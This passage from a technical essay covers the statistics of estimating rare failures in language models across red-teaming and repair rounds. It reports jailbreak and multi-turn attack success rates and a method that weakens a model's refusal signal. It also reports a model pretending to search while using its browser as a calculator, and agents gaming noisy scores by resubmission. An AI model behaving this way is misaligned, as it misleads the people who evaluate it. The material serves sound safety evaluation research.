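At 95% confidence, the added term is about 5.05/√n. It exceeds 100% after 25 queries and is still 5% after 10,000, far above the medical model's estimate of 0.07%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 25 million queries. The term is this large partly because the formula must hold in the worst case. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) finds that the typical error of s/n can be as large as about 0.78/√n, or 0.8 percentage points after 10,000 queries. If failures are rare, the error is usually much smaller. With seven types seen once, it is around 0.03 percentage points, which is still more than a third of the estimate. *Concentration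 inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) shows that without some assumption about the distribution, this relative error does not necessarily disappear with more data.

Developers can get a much tighter bound from a second batch of queries. They freeze the list of known failure types after the first 10,000 queries, run 10,000 more on the same model, and count the queries that produce a type not on the list. Each new query does so with a probability equal to the unseen mass, so the Clopper-Pearson bound applies. Two such queries would give a bound of 0.063%. This bound still assumes that every repair works and does no harm. Developers who can run another 10,000 queries may do better to run them on the repaired model, because the bound then includes the effects of bad repairs. The main use of s/n is to indicate, before any repair and without extra queries, whether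 it is worth searching for more types. Predicting how far s/n would fall with further testing requires extrapolation.

### Why each round needs fresh queries

If the developers of the medical model save money by writing one set of 10,000 test queries and reusing it in every round, the final test result will be far too favourable. They train the model on the queries it failed, so it will soon pass them all.

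Fresh queries solve this problem but leave a smaller one. A model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,000 queries without a failure. If the developers make 20 such models, one after another, and test each on fresh queries, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. They can correct for this by dividing the permitted error probability by the number of rounds K. For ten rounds, they compute each bound at an error probability of 0.5% instead of 5%, and all ten bounds then hold together with at least 95% probability. For a clean test the bound becomes

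ln(20K)/n

The corrected bound is 5.3/n for ten rounds and 7.6/n for a hundred, compared with 3/n for a single test. The correction is unnecessary if the developers decide in advance which model is final and base the bound on a single test of it.

Reusing the same queries is harder to correct for, because each new model may depend on what the developers learned from earlier results. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how much reuse can inflate a score. They generated 10,000 random features for each data point and assigned the labels by coin toss, so no program could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They then selected 500 features, using a training set and a separate holdout set to check each choice. The resulting program scored over 63% on both sets.

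They also prove a simple rule. If a test has probability β of giving a misleading result for any model fixed in advance, and the developers could have received M different sequences of feedback so far, the probability of a misleading result is at most M · β. The bound therefore depends on how much the developers learn from the test. Suppose an outside tester keeps the queries secret and reports only whether the model passed. If the loop ends at the first pass, the developers can reach round ten only by failing nine times. Dividing the error probability by ten is then sufficient, even though the tester uses the same queries throughout. If the tester instead reports the number of failures each time, there are about 10³⁶ possible sequences before the tenth test. A clean result in that test supports a bound of about 86/n, or 0.86% for 10,000 queries. If the developers receive the failed queries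 themselves, there are so many possible sequences that the rule gives no useful bound.

Dwork and colleagues also designed Thresholdout, a method that safely gives out more information. It compares the developer's own result with the result on the secret data. If the two agree, it only confirms this; otherwise, it returns the result on the secret data with random noise added. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false gain.

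In practice, reusing test examples often does less damage than the theory allows. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a small language model propose changes to a program that classifies forest types. Each run lasted 200 rounds and used the same 2,000 or 10,000 examples to decide which changes to keep. With common selection methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. Yet the reused examples overstated the total gain by less than half a percentage point on average. When the researchers told the model only whether each change was accepted, and divided the allowed error probability among all possible histories, they found no false improvements among the accepted changes. Removal rounds are less favourable, because developers need to see failures to repair them, whereas the model in this experiment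 never saw the test examples.

The practical answer is to use separate sets of data for separate steps. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does this for a guardrail, a model that screens inputs for attacks. The researchers use one set to help produce candidate instructions for the guardrail, a second to choose between them and bound the share of attacks they miss, and a third only for the final evaluation. The developers of the medical model could likewise repair failures from one set of queries and leave another unused until the repairs are finished.

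### When the judge makes mistakes

People cannot read three million answers, so another language model usually judges them. If it detects a share t of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, it flags answers at a rate of

f + (t − f) · R

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses this relation to estimate the true failure rate R from the flagged rate. A judge that misses 20% of failures and raises no false alarms flags answers at a rate of 0.8R. The developers therefore have to divide their bound by 0.8, which raises it by a quarter. A clean test of n queries then supports a bound of 3.75/n instead of 3/n, and a bound of one in 1,000 takes 3,750 queries.

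False alarms distort the estimate more when failures are rare. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a perfect model has a flagged rate of 1%, and a model with a risk of one in 1,000 has a flagged rate of 1.08%. To tell the two models apart, the developers would have to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. It is easier to have doctors check the flagged answers, about 100 out of 10,000, which leaves only the misses to correct for.

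The developers also have to estimate the judge's miss rate. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) do this with a small set of human-labelled answers, and tighten the pass mark to allow for the uncertainty. They warn that their approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest using Clopper-Pearson bounds there. Suppose the judge misses 20 of 100 answers that doctors have marked as unsafe. At 97.5% confidence, its true miss rate could be as high as 29%. If the developers allow another 2.5% chance of error for the test itself, and the judge flags none of n answers, they can bound the rate of unsafe answers at about 5.2/n with 95% confidence overall.

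Misses of this size are realistic. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts checked 270 answers and found 26 violations that the automated judge had missed. The paper reports a rate of 9.6%, which is the share of all 270 answers, but the judge missed about 13% of the roughly 195 actual violations. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two judges from different model families agreed closely on when a model refuses harmless requests but differed substantially on which answers are harmful.

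A miss rate measured on one model may not apply to the next. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of the answers could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. An increase from 20% to 44% would raise the correction factor from 1.25 to 1.8. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one measurement of a judge's errors for several models can bias the comparison between them. Safety fine-tuning often changes a model's style, so the developers should measure the miss rate again on the final model.

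Repeated removal can also increase the share of failures that the judge misses, because the developers repair only what it flags. Suppose the judge always detects a wrong dose but never detects a dangerous combination of medicines that the patient mentions in passing. At first it may miss 20% of all failures. After several successful rounds the wrong doses are gone, and it misses 100% of the remaining failures. The flagged rate is then zero, and dividing it by 0.8 still gives zero. To detect this, doctors would have to check a random sample of the answers that the judge passed as safe. But the rule of three applies to their sample too, so they would have to read three million of those answers to show that fewer than one in a million is unsafe.

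## Can failures too rare to appear in tests be forecast?

The repeated-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues covered five models. For each, the table gives the share of the 313 harmful requests that drew a harmful answer when the model always chose the most probable next word, and the share that drew at least one in 10,000 random answers:

| Model | Most probable words only | At least one in 10,000 answers |
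|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If a query has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, a test that samples one answer will miss the risk 99.99% of the time, yet 10,000 answers have a 63% chance of including a harmful one. Even if a model does well on such tests, most harmful requests may therefore still carry a small risk of a harmful answer. Testing a model by always choosing its most probable next word is weaker still, because users normally get randomly sampled answers. Confidence bounds from that test don't apply to the system people use.

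Some of the increase may come from false alarms by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if every answer were safe. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge's false alarm rate is far lower, at least on Olmo's answers.

When testers record only passes and failures, n queries without a failure can bound the failure rate no lower than 3/n, by the rule of three. A query with a one-in-100 risk of failure and one with a one-in-a-million risk will both usually pass. Forecasting methods measure this difference in risk and use it to predict failures that did not appear in the test.

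### Sampling from a less safe model

Measuring a risk of one in 10,000 by plain repetition takes tens of thousands of answers to each query. Importance sampling needs fewer. Testers draw the answers from a less safe version of the model, which produces harmful ones often, and then correct for the difference. Angell and colleagues estimate the query risk from k such answers as

q(c) ≈ (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · P_target(xᵢ) / P_unsafe(xᵢ)

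Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge labels answer xᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise. P_target and P_unsafe are the probabilities that the target model and the less safe version give exactly that answer. Anyone with access to the weights can calculate both.

Suppose half of the less safe version's answers are harmful, and that version is 5,000 times as likely as the target to give each of them. About 500 of 1,000 answers sampled from the less safe version are then harmful, and the target's estimated rate of harmful answers is 500 × (1/5,000) / 1,000, or one in 10,000.

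A thousand answers from the target itself would have a 90% chance of containing no harmful one.

To make the less safe version, Angell and colleagues compare the model's internal signals on harmful and harmless requests, and weaken the signal that leads it to refuse. Weakening this signal further produces more harmful answers, but the answers resemble the target's less and the estimate becomes noisier. An automatic search finds a good balance. The method matches the results of plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and can estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

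The less safe version must be able to produce every harmful output that the target can. Suppose the medical model answers a certain query with a wrong dose once in 10,000 times and with a dangerous combination of medicines equally often. If the less safe version gives wrong doses but never recommends the combination, the estimate settles at one in 10,000, half the true risk. More samples would neither correct the error nor reveal it. This could easily happen if the less safe version differs from the target only in refusing less often, because recommending a bad combination is not a failure to refuse.

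Angell and colleagues meet the condition by mixing some of the target's word probabilities into those of the less safe version. The estimate is then correct on average, but a single run can still be badly wrong. If the mixed version recommends the combination only once in a billion answers, a run of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it. If a run does include it, that answer counts 100,000 times and the estimated probability is 100, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. An estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero for one request but 14% for a reworded version of it.

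The comparison with plain repetition also used only 10,000 answers per query, so it cannot confirm estimates far below one in 10,000. For the same request, the estimate for Phi-4 was five in a trillion, which may be right but is impractical to check by repetition.

### Rare inputs

Some failures are rare because the query is rare, even if the model always answers it the same way. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) called the general task low probability estimation, which means finding the probability that a random input leads to a given kind of output when that probability is too small for random sampling to measure. They studied single-token outputs from models with one, two and four layers. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to learn the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000.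 Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

Importance sampling, which here means searching for inputs that trigger the output and then correcting for how unusual they are, did best. If the search finds none, the estimate will probably be zero. This is a problem for repeated removal because an estimate based on the same kind of search as the removal rounds will miss the same failures. Wu and Hilton note that training a model to lower such an estimate is essentially adversarial training.

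Their other approach needs no example of the failure. It fits a distribution to the model's internal signals on ordinary inputs and calculates how often the rare output would occur under that distribution. One version splits each recorded signal into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them across recordings, so n recordings yield n² artificial cases. The approach was less accurate than searching in their tests, but they give an example where searching fails. If a program scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, yet the output's probability is easy to calculate by treating the results as random.

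Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, confirm that importance sampling often gives zero for the rarest outputs. They instead adapt multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. A probability of one in a billion is the product of nine steps with a probability of one in ten each. Their method is often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates count equally. When underestimates count much more, the recombination method can do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer who wants to stay below a threshold would probably prefer that, but any particular estimate could still be too low. All these results concern one word piece from a very small model, whereas a dangerous medical answer may run to several paragraphs.

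### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how high the highest query risk will be in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They first convert each query risk q into a score:

ψ = −log(−log q)

A higher score means a higher risk. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives three possible shapes for the distribution of the highest value in a large sample. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution. In that case, the logarithm of S is close to a straight line for high scores:

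log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast a deployment of n queries, they look for the score that one query in n exceeds. There S = 1/n, so log S = −log n. Substituting this gives −log n = aψ + b, and therefore

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints this last step with log n − b, apparently a sign error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives it with log n + b. The corresponding query risk is exp(−exp(−ψ)).

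On this line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies log q by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a risk above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a risk above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by another third gives about 2.67, so one query in 10,000 should have a risk above 0.2%. For one in 100,000, the exponent is about 1.78 and the risk 1.7%. The developers would therefore expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include one with a risk of nearly 2%, although no query in the test came close to that.

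Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% underestimated the risk of the worst query. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, underestimated that risk 72% of the time.

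Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as the query risk, because a computer can calculate it in a single pass. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest risk would exceed 50%. Angell and colleagues suggest using their importance-sampling estimates instead of the fixed sentence's probability. They tested a related forecast on 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, using a random 30% to predict the highest risk among the rest. The predictions were good, but each request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request appeared in both groups, which made the task easier than forecasting the risk of a new kind of request.

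### Why a forecast is not a bound

A 95% upper confidence bound should be too low in at most 5% of repeated tests. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low in 34%, and even knowing ψ(n) exactly would not give a 95% bound. On average, one query in n exceeds ψ(n), so the riskiest of n independent queries exceeds it 63% of the time. For a bound that holds with 95% probability, the developers would need the score that only one query in 20n exceeds. They would have to extrapolate the line to 20 times as many queries, and the line would still have to be accurate.

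Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions behind the line. The first is that it stays straight up to deployment scale. If high risks become rare more slowly than the line predicts, the forecast is too low. The second is that the test includes the kinds of queries that will have the highest risks in use. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. If the scores of ordinary prompts carry no information about such prompts, no forecast based on those scores can predict their risk. The same problem arises with a behaviour that only a particular cue triggers.

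In an experiment with real user prompts marked as toxic, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

Removal rounds may make such errors more likely. If the developers of the medical model repair every dosing error they find, the highest scores in the next test fall, but a rare kind of failure they have not found may stay as dangerous as before. The new line then describes the queries they have repaired, and extending it gives a reassuring forecast even though the worst queries in deployment are of another kind.

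Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest risks follow the line. They repeatedly split the training queries into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and adjust the weights to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst risk. A gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. But a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer, so they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training. Their check found no such leaks.

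This approach also avoids a drawback of importance sampling, which works by producing many failures. Those failures may be acceptable if they are wrong doses in a text file, but they could be dangerous if they come from an agent with access to real systems.

### Repeated attempts and long conversations

Attackers can try the same request many times. If every request had the same risk q per attempt, the share that succeeded at least once in N attempts would be 1 − (1 − q)^N. In practice, some requests succeed quickly and others hold out much longer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this by fitting a distribution to the risks of the different requests. If a share A of the requests has succeeded after n attempts, they forecast the share after N attempts as

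1 − (1 − A) · (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from the fitted distribution, and a small α means that many requests have very low risks. For example, if attacks succeed on 60% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. Feng and colleagues caution that the fit may change with a different set of requests or kind of attack.

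Risk also builds up within a conversation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, show that if each of T turns has at least a probability p of being unsafe, given that all earlier turns were safe, the probability of at least one unsafe turn is at least

1 − (1 − p)^T

If every turn carries at least a 1% risk of failure, whatever came before it, a 20-turn conversation goes wrong at least 18% of the time. Calculating a maximum would require an upper limit on the risk of each turn after every possible earlier exchange, including the model's own replies, and good results on single questions do not provide that limit. Li and colleagues prove that two models can have the same training loss on single requests even though one is unsafe in every turn of a conversation and the other in none.

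Angell and colleagues explain how importance sampling could cover whole conversations, with a second model playing the user. The correction for a conversation is the product of the corrections for its turns. If the less safe version is ten times as likely as the model being tested to give the sampled answer in each of ten turns, the conversation counts for only one ten-billionth in the estimate. Small differences per turn can therefore make the estimate depend on a few unusual conversations, and the number of samples needed may grow quickly with conversation length.

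### Predicting rates before release

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) write in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that the events that matter most may be almost impossible to observe in testing yet occur regularly in public use. For more common failures, developers can check a forecast against what happens after release, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model write the next reply, and used the share of unsafe replies as the forecast. Using real conversations also makes the test harder to recognise. A detector classified at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of the simulated ones.

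Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts correlated strongly with the rates after release (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale) and were usually within a factor of two to five. In one case, Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test set-up and the real system, which better engineering could reduce. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

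Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. But the simulation came closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer who has just finished a removal round would expect such a change and want to know its size.

The method can still count only failures that occur in the simulation. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimate for it, as in importance sampling. Oversampling would not reveal failures that depend on a new tool or ability, because the old conversations may contain nothing that triggers them.

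## What have repeated rounds achieved in practice?

A few removal rounds can make a model much harder to attack. It is far less certain that they also make the model fail less often in ordinary use, because few experiments collect enough data to measure this. The main experiments are also short, and the longest improved the same model only three times in a row.

The results are easy to misread because researchers use three measures. The attack success rate is the share of deliberate attacks that succeed. Effort is the time or number of attempts needed to find one failure. The ordinary failure rate is how often the model answers unsafely when nobody is trying to cause trouble. A bound on the average risk depends mostly on this last rate unless attacks are common.

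### Redwood's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt at Redwood Research to stop a story generator from writing injuries into its stories. The generator read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A second model, the classifier, scored how likely each proposal was to add an injury, and the system discarded every proposal that scored above a cut-off. A failure was a sentence that added an injury but got past the classifier.

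The team trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts, then ran three rounds of adversarial training. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious excerpts that fooled the classifier. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those excerpts. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on data that included the new examples.

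After the three rounds, the average time to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. At 26 minutes each, a contractor could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day. Most of the failures found after the three rounds also got past the earlier classifiers, so the extra training had probably not created them. They also tended to describe milder injuries. But when members of the research team attacked the classifier with tricks the contractors had not used, they again found failures with direct injuries.

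The team also measured failures on ordinary text. Among 100,033 randomly drawn excerpts, 2,447 contained an injury. The first and final classifiers each missed two of these. Two misses give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.26% on the share of injuries missed. The final classifier accepted roughly 74,000 excerpts, so the corresponding bound on the share of injurious excerpts among those it accepts is about 85 in a million.

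This test was too small to show an improvement. A classifier that misses two injuries on average will miss none in 14% of such tests, so even a perfect score for the final classifier would have been weak evidence of progress. A classifier that missed half as many injuries on average would still have missed two or more 26% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, the team would have needed about 36 misses from the first classifier. That would have required 18 times as many excerpts, or 1.8 million, with at least two people labelling each one.

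### Why the measures do not convert into each other

Suppose one in 10,000 queries to the medical model is a deliberate attack, and the model fails on one in 1,000 of the rest. If removal rounds cut the attack success rate from 86% to 31%, the average risk falls by 5%, from about 1,086 to 1,031 failures per million queries. If the rounds instead halve the failure rate on ordinary queries and leave the attack success rate at 86%, the average risk falls by 46%. A developer who reports only attack success could therefore report a large improvement that makes no difference to most patients.

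The effort needed to find a failure is also hard to convert into a failure rate. Search time may double because failures have become half as common among the texts people try, or because a few favourite tricks have stopped working and people need time to invent others. In the second case, someone with new tricks may find failures as fast as before. The more serious failures that Redwood's own researchers found suggest that the second explanation was at least partly right in that project.

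### One repair and a second search

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, repaired a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and then searched it for failures again. Their attacking model combined topics, invented identities, goals and tactics into requests that looked legitimate, and gradually used the successful combinations more often. The fault could lie in the reward model, which scores answers during training. If it gives a harmful answer a high score, further training teaches the language model to produce more like it. Liang and colleagues therefore corrected the reward model first and then used it to retrain the language model.

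The rate of finding vulnerabilities was 63.5% in the first search and 4.3% in the search after the repair. The experiment consists of only one repair and one new search, so it doesn't show how much a second repair would achieve. The repair also helped with harmful requests from other collections. The share of answers that the judge did not rate as completely safe was 3% on StrongReject and 5% on HarmBench, two standard tests.

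Part of the remaining 4.3% may be hard to remove. Liang and colleagues found that the surviving failures often involved complex reasoning or ambiguous requests, where people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. They argue that training against these cases would make the model refuse too much. They did not test this on the surviving failures, but another of their experiments suggests a similar trade-off. When they left out the training examples that discourage needless refusals, the share of unsafe answers on StrongReject fell from 3% to 1%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 19%.

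If this account is right, the surviving failures resemble the resistant faults that invalidate the N/(erT) bound, because repeating the same kind of repair does not remove them.

The 4.3% failure rate after the repair also depends on the judge's accuracy. Three security researchers checked the judge's labels on 100 answers from the first search and agreed with every "safe" label. If about 36 of those answers were safe, in line with the discovery rate, then at 95% confidence up to 8% of the answers the judge passes could be unsafe, which is higher than the failure rate it found.

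### Rounds with a gate

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, automated the whole loop and applied it to four much larger models. In each round, three attack methods first turn harmful requests into prompts that might get past the model's safety training. Every successful attack becomes possible training material. The system then runs short trials that pair each source of attacks with different training methods, chooses at most two promising combinations, and runs full training with each.

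A new version can replace the current model only if its attack success rate is lower, normally measured on 128 requests kept out of training. The share of harmless requests it fully answers and its accuracy in following instructions must also each stay within three percentage points of the original model's. Because the comparison is with the original model, a loss of two points in every round cannot build up unnoticed. Of the versions that meet these conditions, the one with the largest fall in attack success becomes the target of the next round. If none does, the loop ends.

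Zheng and colleagues ran their main test of generalisation with X-Teaming, an attack not used in training, in which several AI agents plan a conversation around a harmful goal and adapt to the model's answers. The attack's average success rate across the four models fell from 86.01% to 31.45%.

| Model | Accepted rounds | Success of attacks similar to those in training | Success of X-Teaming | Harmless requests fully answered |
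|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 11.1% → 0.5% | 80.5% → 17.0% | 96.0% → 98.8% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 85.2% → 2.6% | 100% → 27.7% | 96.0% → 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 35.2% → 0.7% | 98.7% → 37.7% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.1% → 0.4% | 64.8% → 43.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% |

The final version of Qwen3.6-27B fails on fewer than one in 200 prompts of the familiar kind, but X-Teaming still succeeds on about one in six harmful goals. One reason is that X-Teaming can try up to ten plans of seven turns each, and a single fully harmful answer counts as success. Quoting only the first figure would understate the risk from a determined attacker by a factor of nearly 40.

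It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from repeating the rounds. For Qwen3.6-27B, an existing method called MAGIC, which trains an attacker and a defender against each other, matched ReSI's X-Teaming rate of 17.0%. However, the share of harmless requests that the model fully answered fell to 92.0%, lower than with ReSI. ReSI did far better on the other two models on which the researchers could run MAGIC.

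The loop's results can depend on the starting model. *Safin-1.5* (Zheng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied the loop to a version of Safin-1 from which developers can remove the parts that hold dangerous knowledge. X-Teaming succeeded against the finished model 32.1% of the time, compared with 64.8% against the original Safin-1. The success rate on HarmBench rose from 0.25% to 1.25%, but that is an increase from one successful request to five out of 400, which is too small to establish that the model got worse.

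### Do the gains level off?

Zheng and colleagues report results for the start and end of each loop but not for every round in between, so readers cannot plot progress round by round. All four loops stopped because no candidate in the next round passed the gate. The models may have reached a limit, but a gate based on a small test can also stop a loop early. For models that already resist most familiar attacks, ReSI measures progress on 50 harder requests. After two rounds, Qwen3.6-27B failed on two of these requests, so a third update could pass only if it failed on at most one and also met the other conditions.

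In the published history of Qwen's second round, attack success also fell unevenly. A short trial lowered it to 16% on the harder requests. A full version with four times as many examples lowered it only to 26% and also failed the condition on following instructions. Reinforcement learning, starting from that rejected version, brought the rate down to 4% after 20 steps, but it rose to 8% by step 50, a difference of two answers out of 50. The final evaluation reused these requests, so the final score on them looks better than it would on new ones.

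Longer runs show the levelling off more clearly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a training method, applying it for about half an hour and checking the score. Unlike in a chain of removal rounds, each method started from the original model, so it did not have to preserve earlier repairs.

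The best methods closed 26% of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy, 40% for hallucination, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. The remaining failure rate also depends on how often the model failed at the start. For example, closing 80% of the gap leaves a failure rate of 10% if the model initially failed on 50% of test items, and 1% if it failed on 5%.

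On average, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. Chen and colleagues also ran twelve agents for a week on each of two larger models, using a combined score for ten kinds of misbehaviour, where 100 would mean perfect behaviour on all ten. For GLM-4-32B, the best acceptable score was 11.2 after two hours, 17.1 after a day, 18.3 after three days and 21.6 at the end of the week. For Qwen2.5-72B, the best acceptable score reached 38.7 by the third day, and the next 112 attempts, over 80 hours, did not improve it.

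Even the scores in these curves are somewhat too high. The winner of each 48-hour search is typically the best of about 150 noisy measurements, so part of its lead is luck. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had exploited the noise by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better score. But Chen and colleagues also checked the selected methods with Petri, an auditing program that was not used to choose them, and found improvements for almost every kind of misbehaviour, so luck cannot explain most of the gain.

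### Residual rates for released models

In a further experiment, a weaker Claude model spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports that the best attempt closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in the Petri audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, after the company's full alignment training, closed 72%, leaving 28% of the gap in a product that people were using.

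In Petri, one model invents difficult situations and another rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, so the 28% is not the share of conversations that go wrong. The result is useful for comparing two versions of a model under the same audit. To estimate residual risk from it, a developer would need to know how often users create similar situations and how much harm each rating represents.

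Zheng and colleagues, who are outside researchers, tested the persistent attack X-Teaming on two released models. It succeeded for 56.7% of harmful goals with GPT-5.6-Luna and 84.9% with Claude Opus 5. *Safin-1.5* reports success rates of 1.9% and 9.3% for the same two models on the simpler prompts of the WildJailbreak collection. The companies had already given both models extensive safety training, so high success rates for persistent attacks are not limited to small research models.

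For ordinary use, the nearest equivalents are the post-release rates that Williams and colleagues used to check their forecasts. These are true residual rates, measured over a known population of queries, but each covers only one known kind of misbehaviour.

### The cost in refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Low failure rates therefore mean little unless the developer also reports over-refusal, the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests. Over-refusal is also a safety problem for the medical model, because a toddler may be at greater risk if a parent asks how much paracetamol is dangerous and gets no answer.

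Ziegler and colleagues credit much of the reliability of Redwood's classifier to its strict cut-off. The system discarded any sentence that scored above about 0.2%, which removed nearly all injuries but also about a quarter of the harmless excerpts. That proportion was roughly the same before and after adversarial training. Losing harmless sentences did little damage because the generator could propose others, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. The losses would matter more in a system that answers patients' questions, because some harmless questions would get no answer.

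In the week-long searches, over-refusal largely determined where progress stopped. With GLM-4-32B, the best acceptable score was 21.6, but one rejected version reached 48.0. That version was safer on nine of the ten kinds of misbehaviour and was rejected only because it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 versions that the researchers' checks rejected, 69 had this problem. The plateau therefore depends partly on how much over-refusal the developer will accept. Chen and colleagues do not regard 21.6 as a proven limit, since a better method might achieve more without extra refusals.

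The ReSI results also suggest that the trade-off is not fixed. Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash became harder to attack and answered more harmless requests. One probable reason is that the training data paired harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar, so the models could not do well by refusing everything that sounded suspicious. The share of harmless requests answered fell by 2.8 percentage points for both Ministral-3-14B and Safin-1. It fell by 8.4 points, from 95.2% to 86.8%, for the version of Safin-1 with removable parts, but this left it only 1.6 points below the original Safin-1.

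Small tests can miss such losses. ReSI's standard gate uses 50 harmless requests, and a new version passes with one extra refusal, a fall of two percentage points, but fails with two. If the original model answered all 50, a new version that refuses 5% of harmless requests has a 28% chance of passing. In the final test, Qwen refused three of 250 requests. This would give a 95% upper bound of about 3% on its over-refusal rate if the test requests were independent of those used to select the model, but some requests were used for both.

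Other losses can also go unnoticed. In the main runs by Chen and colleagues, the method selected for each of the ten kinds of misbehaviour lowered the model's accuracy in following instructions, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. All ten passed the capability check, because it reliably detects only losses larger than about 11 to 13 points. If a medical model is instructed to give every dose in milligrams, a loss of this size could cause new unsafe answers that the original safety tests do not cover.

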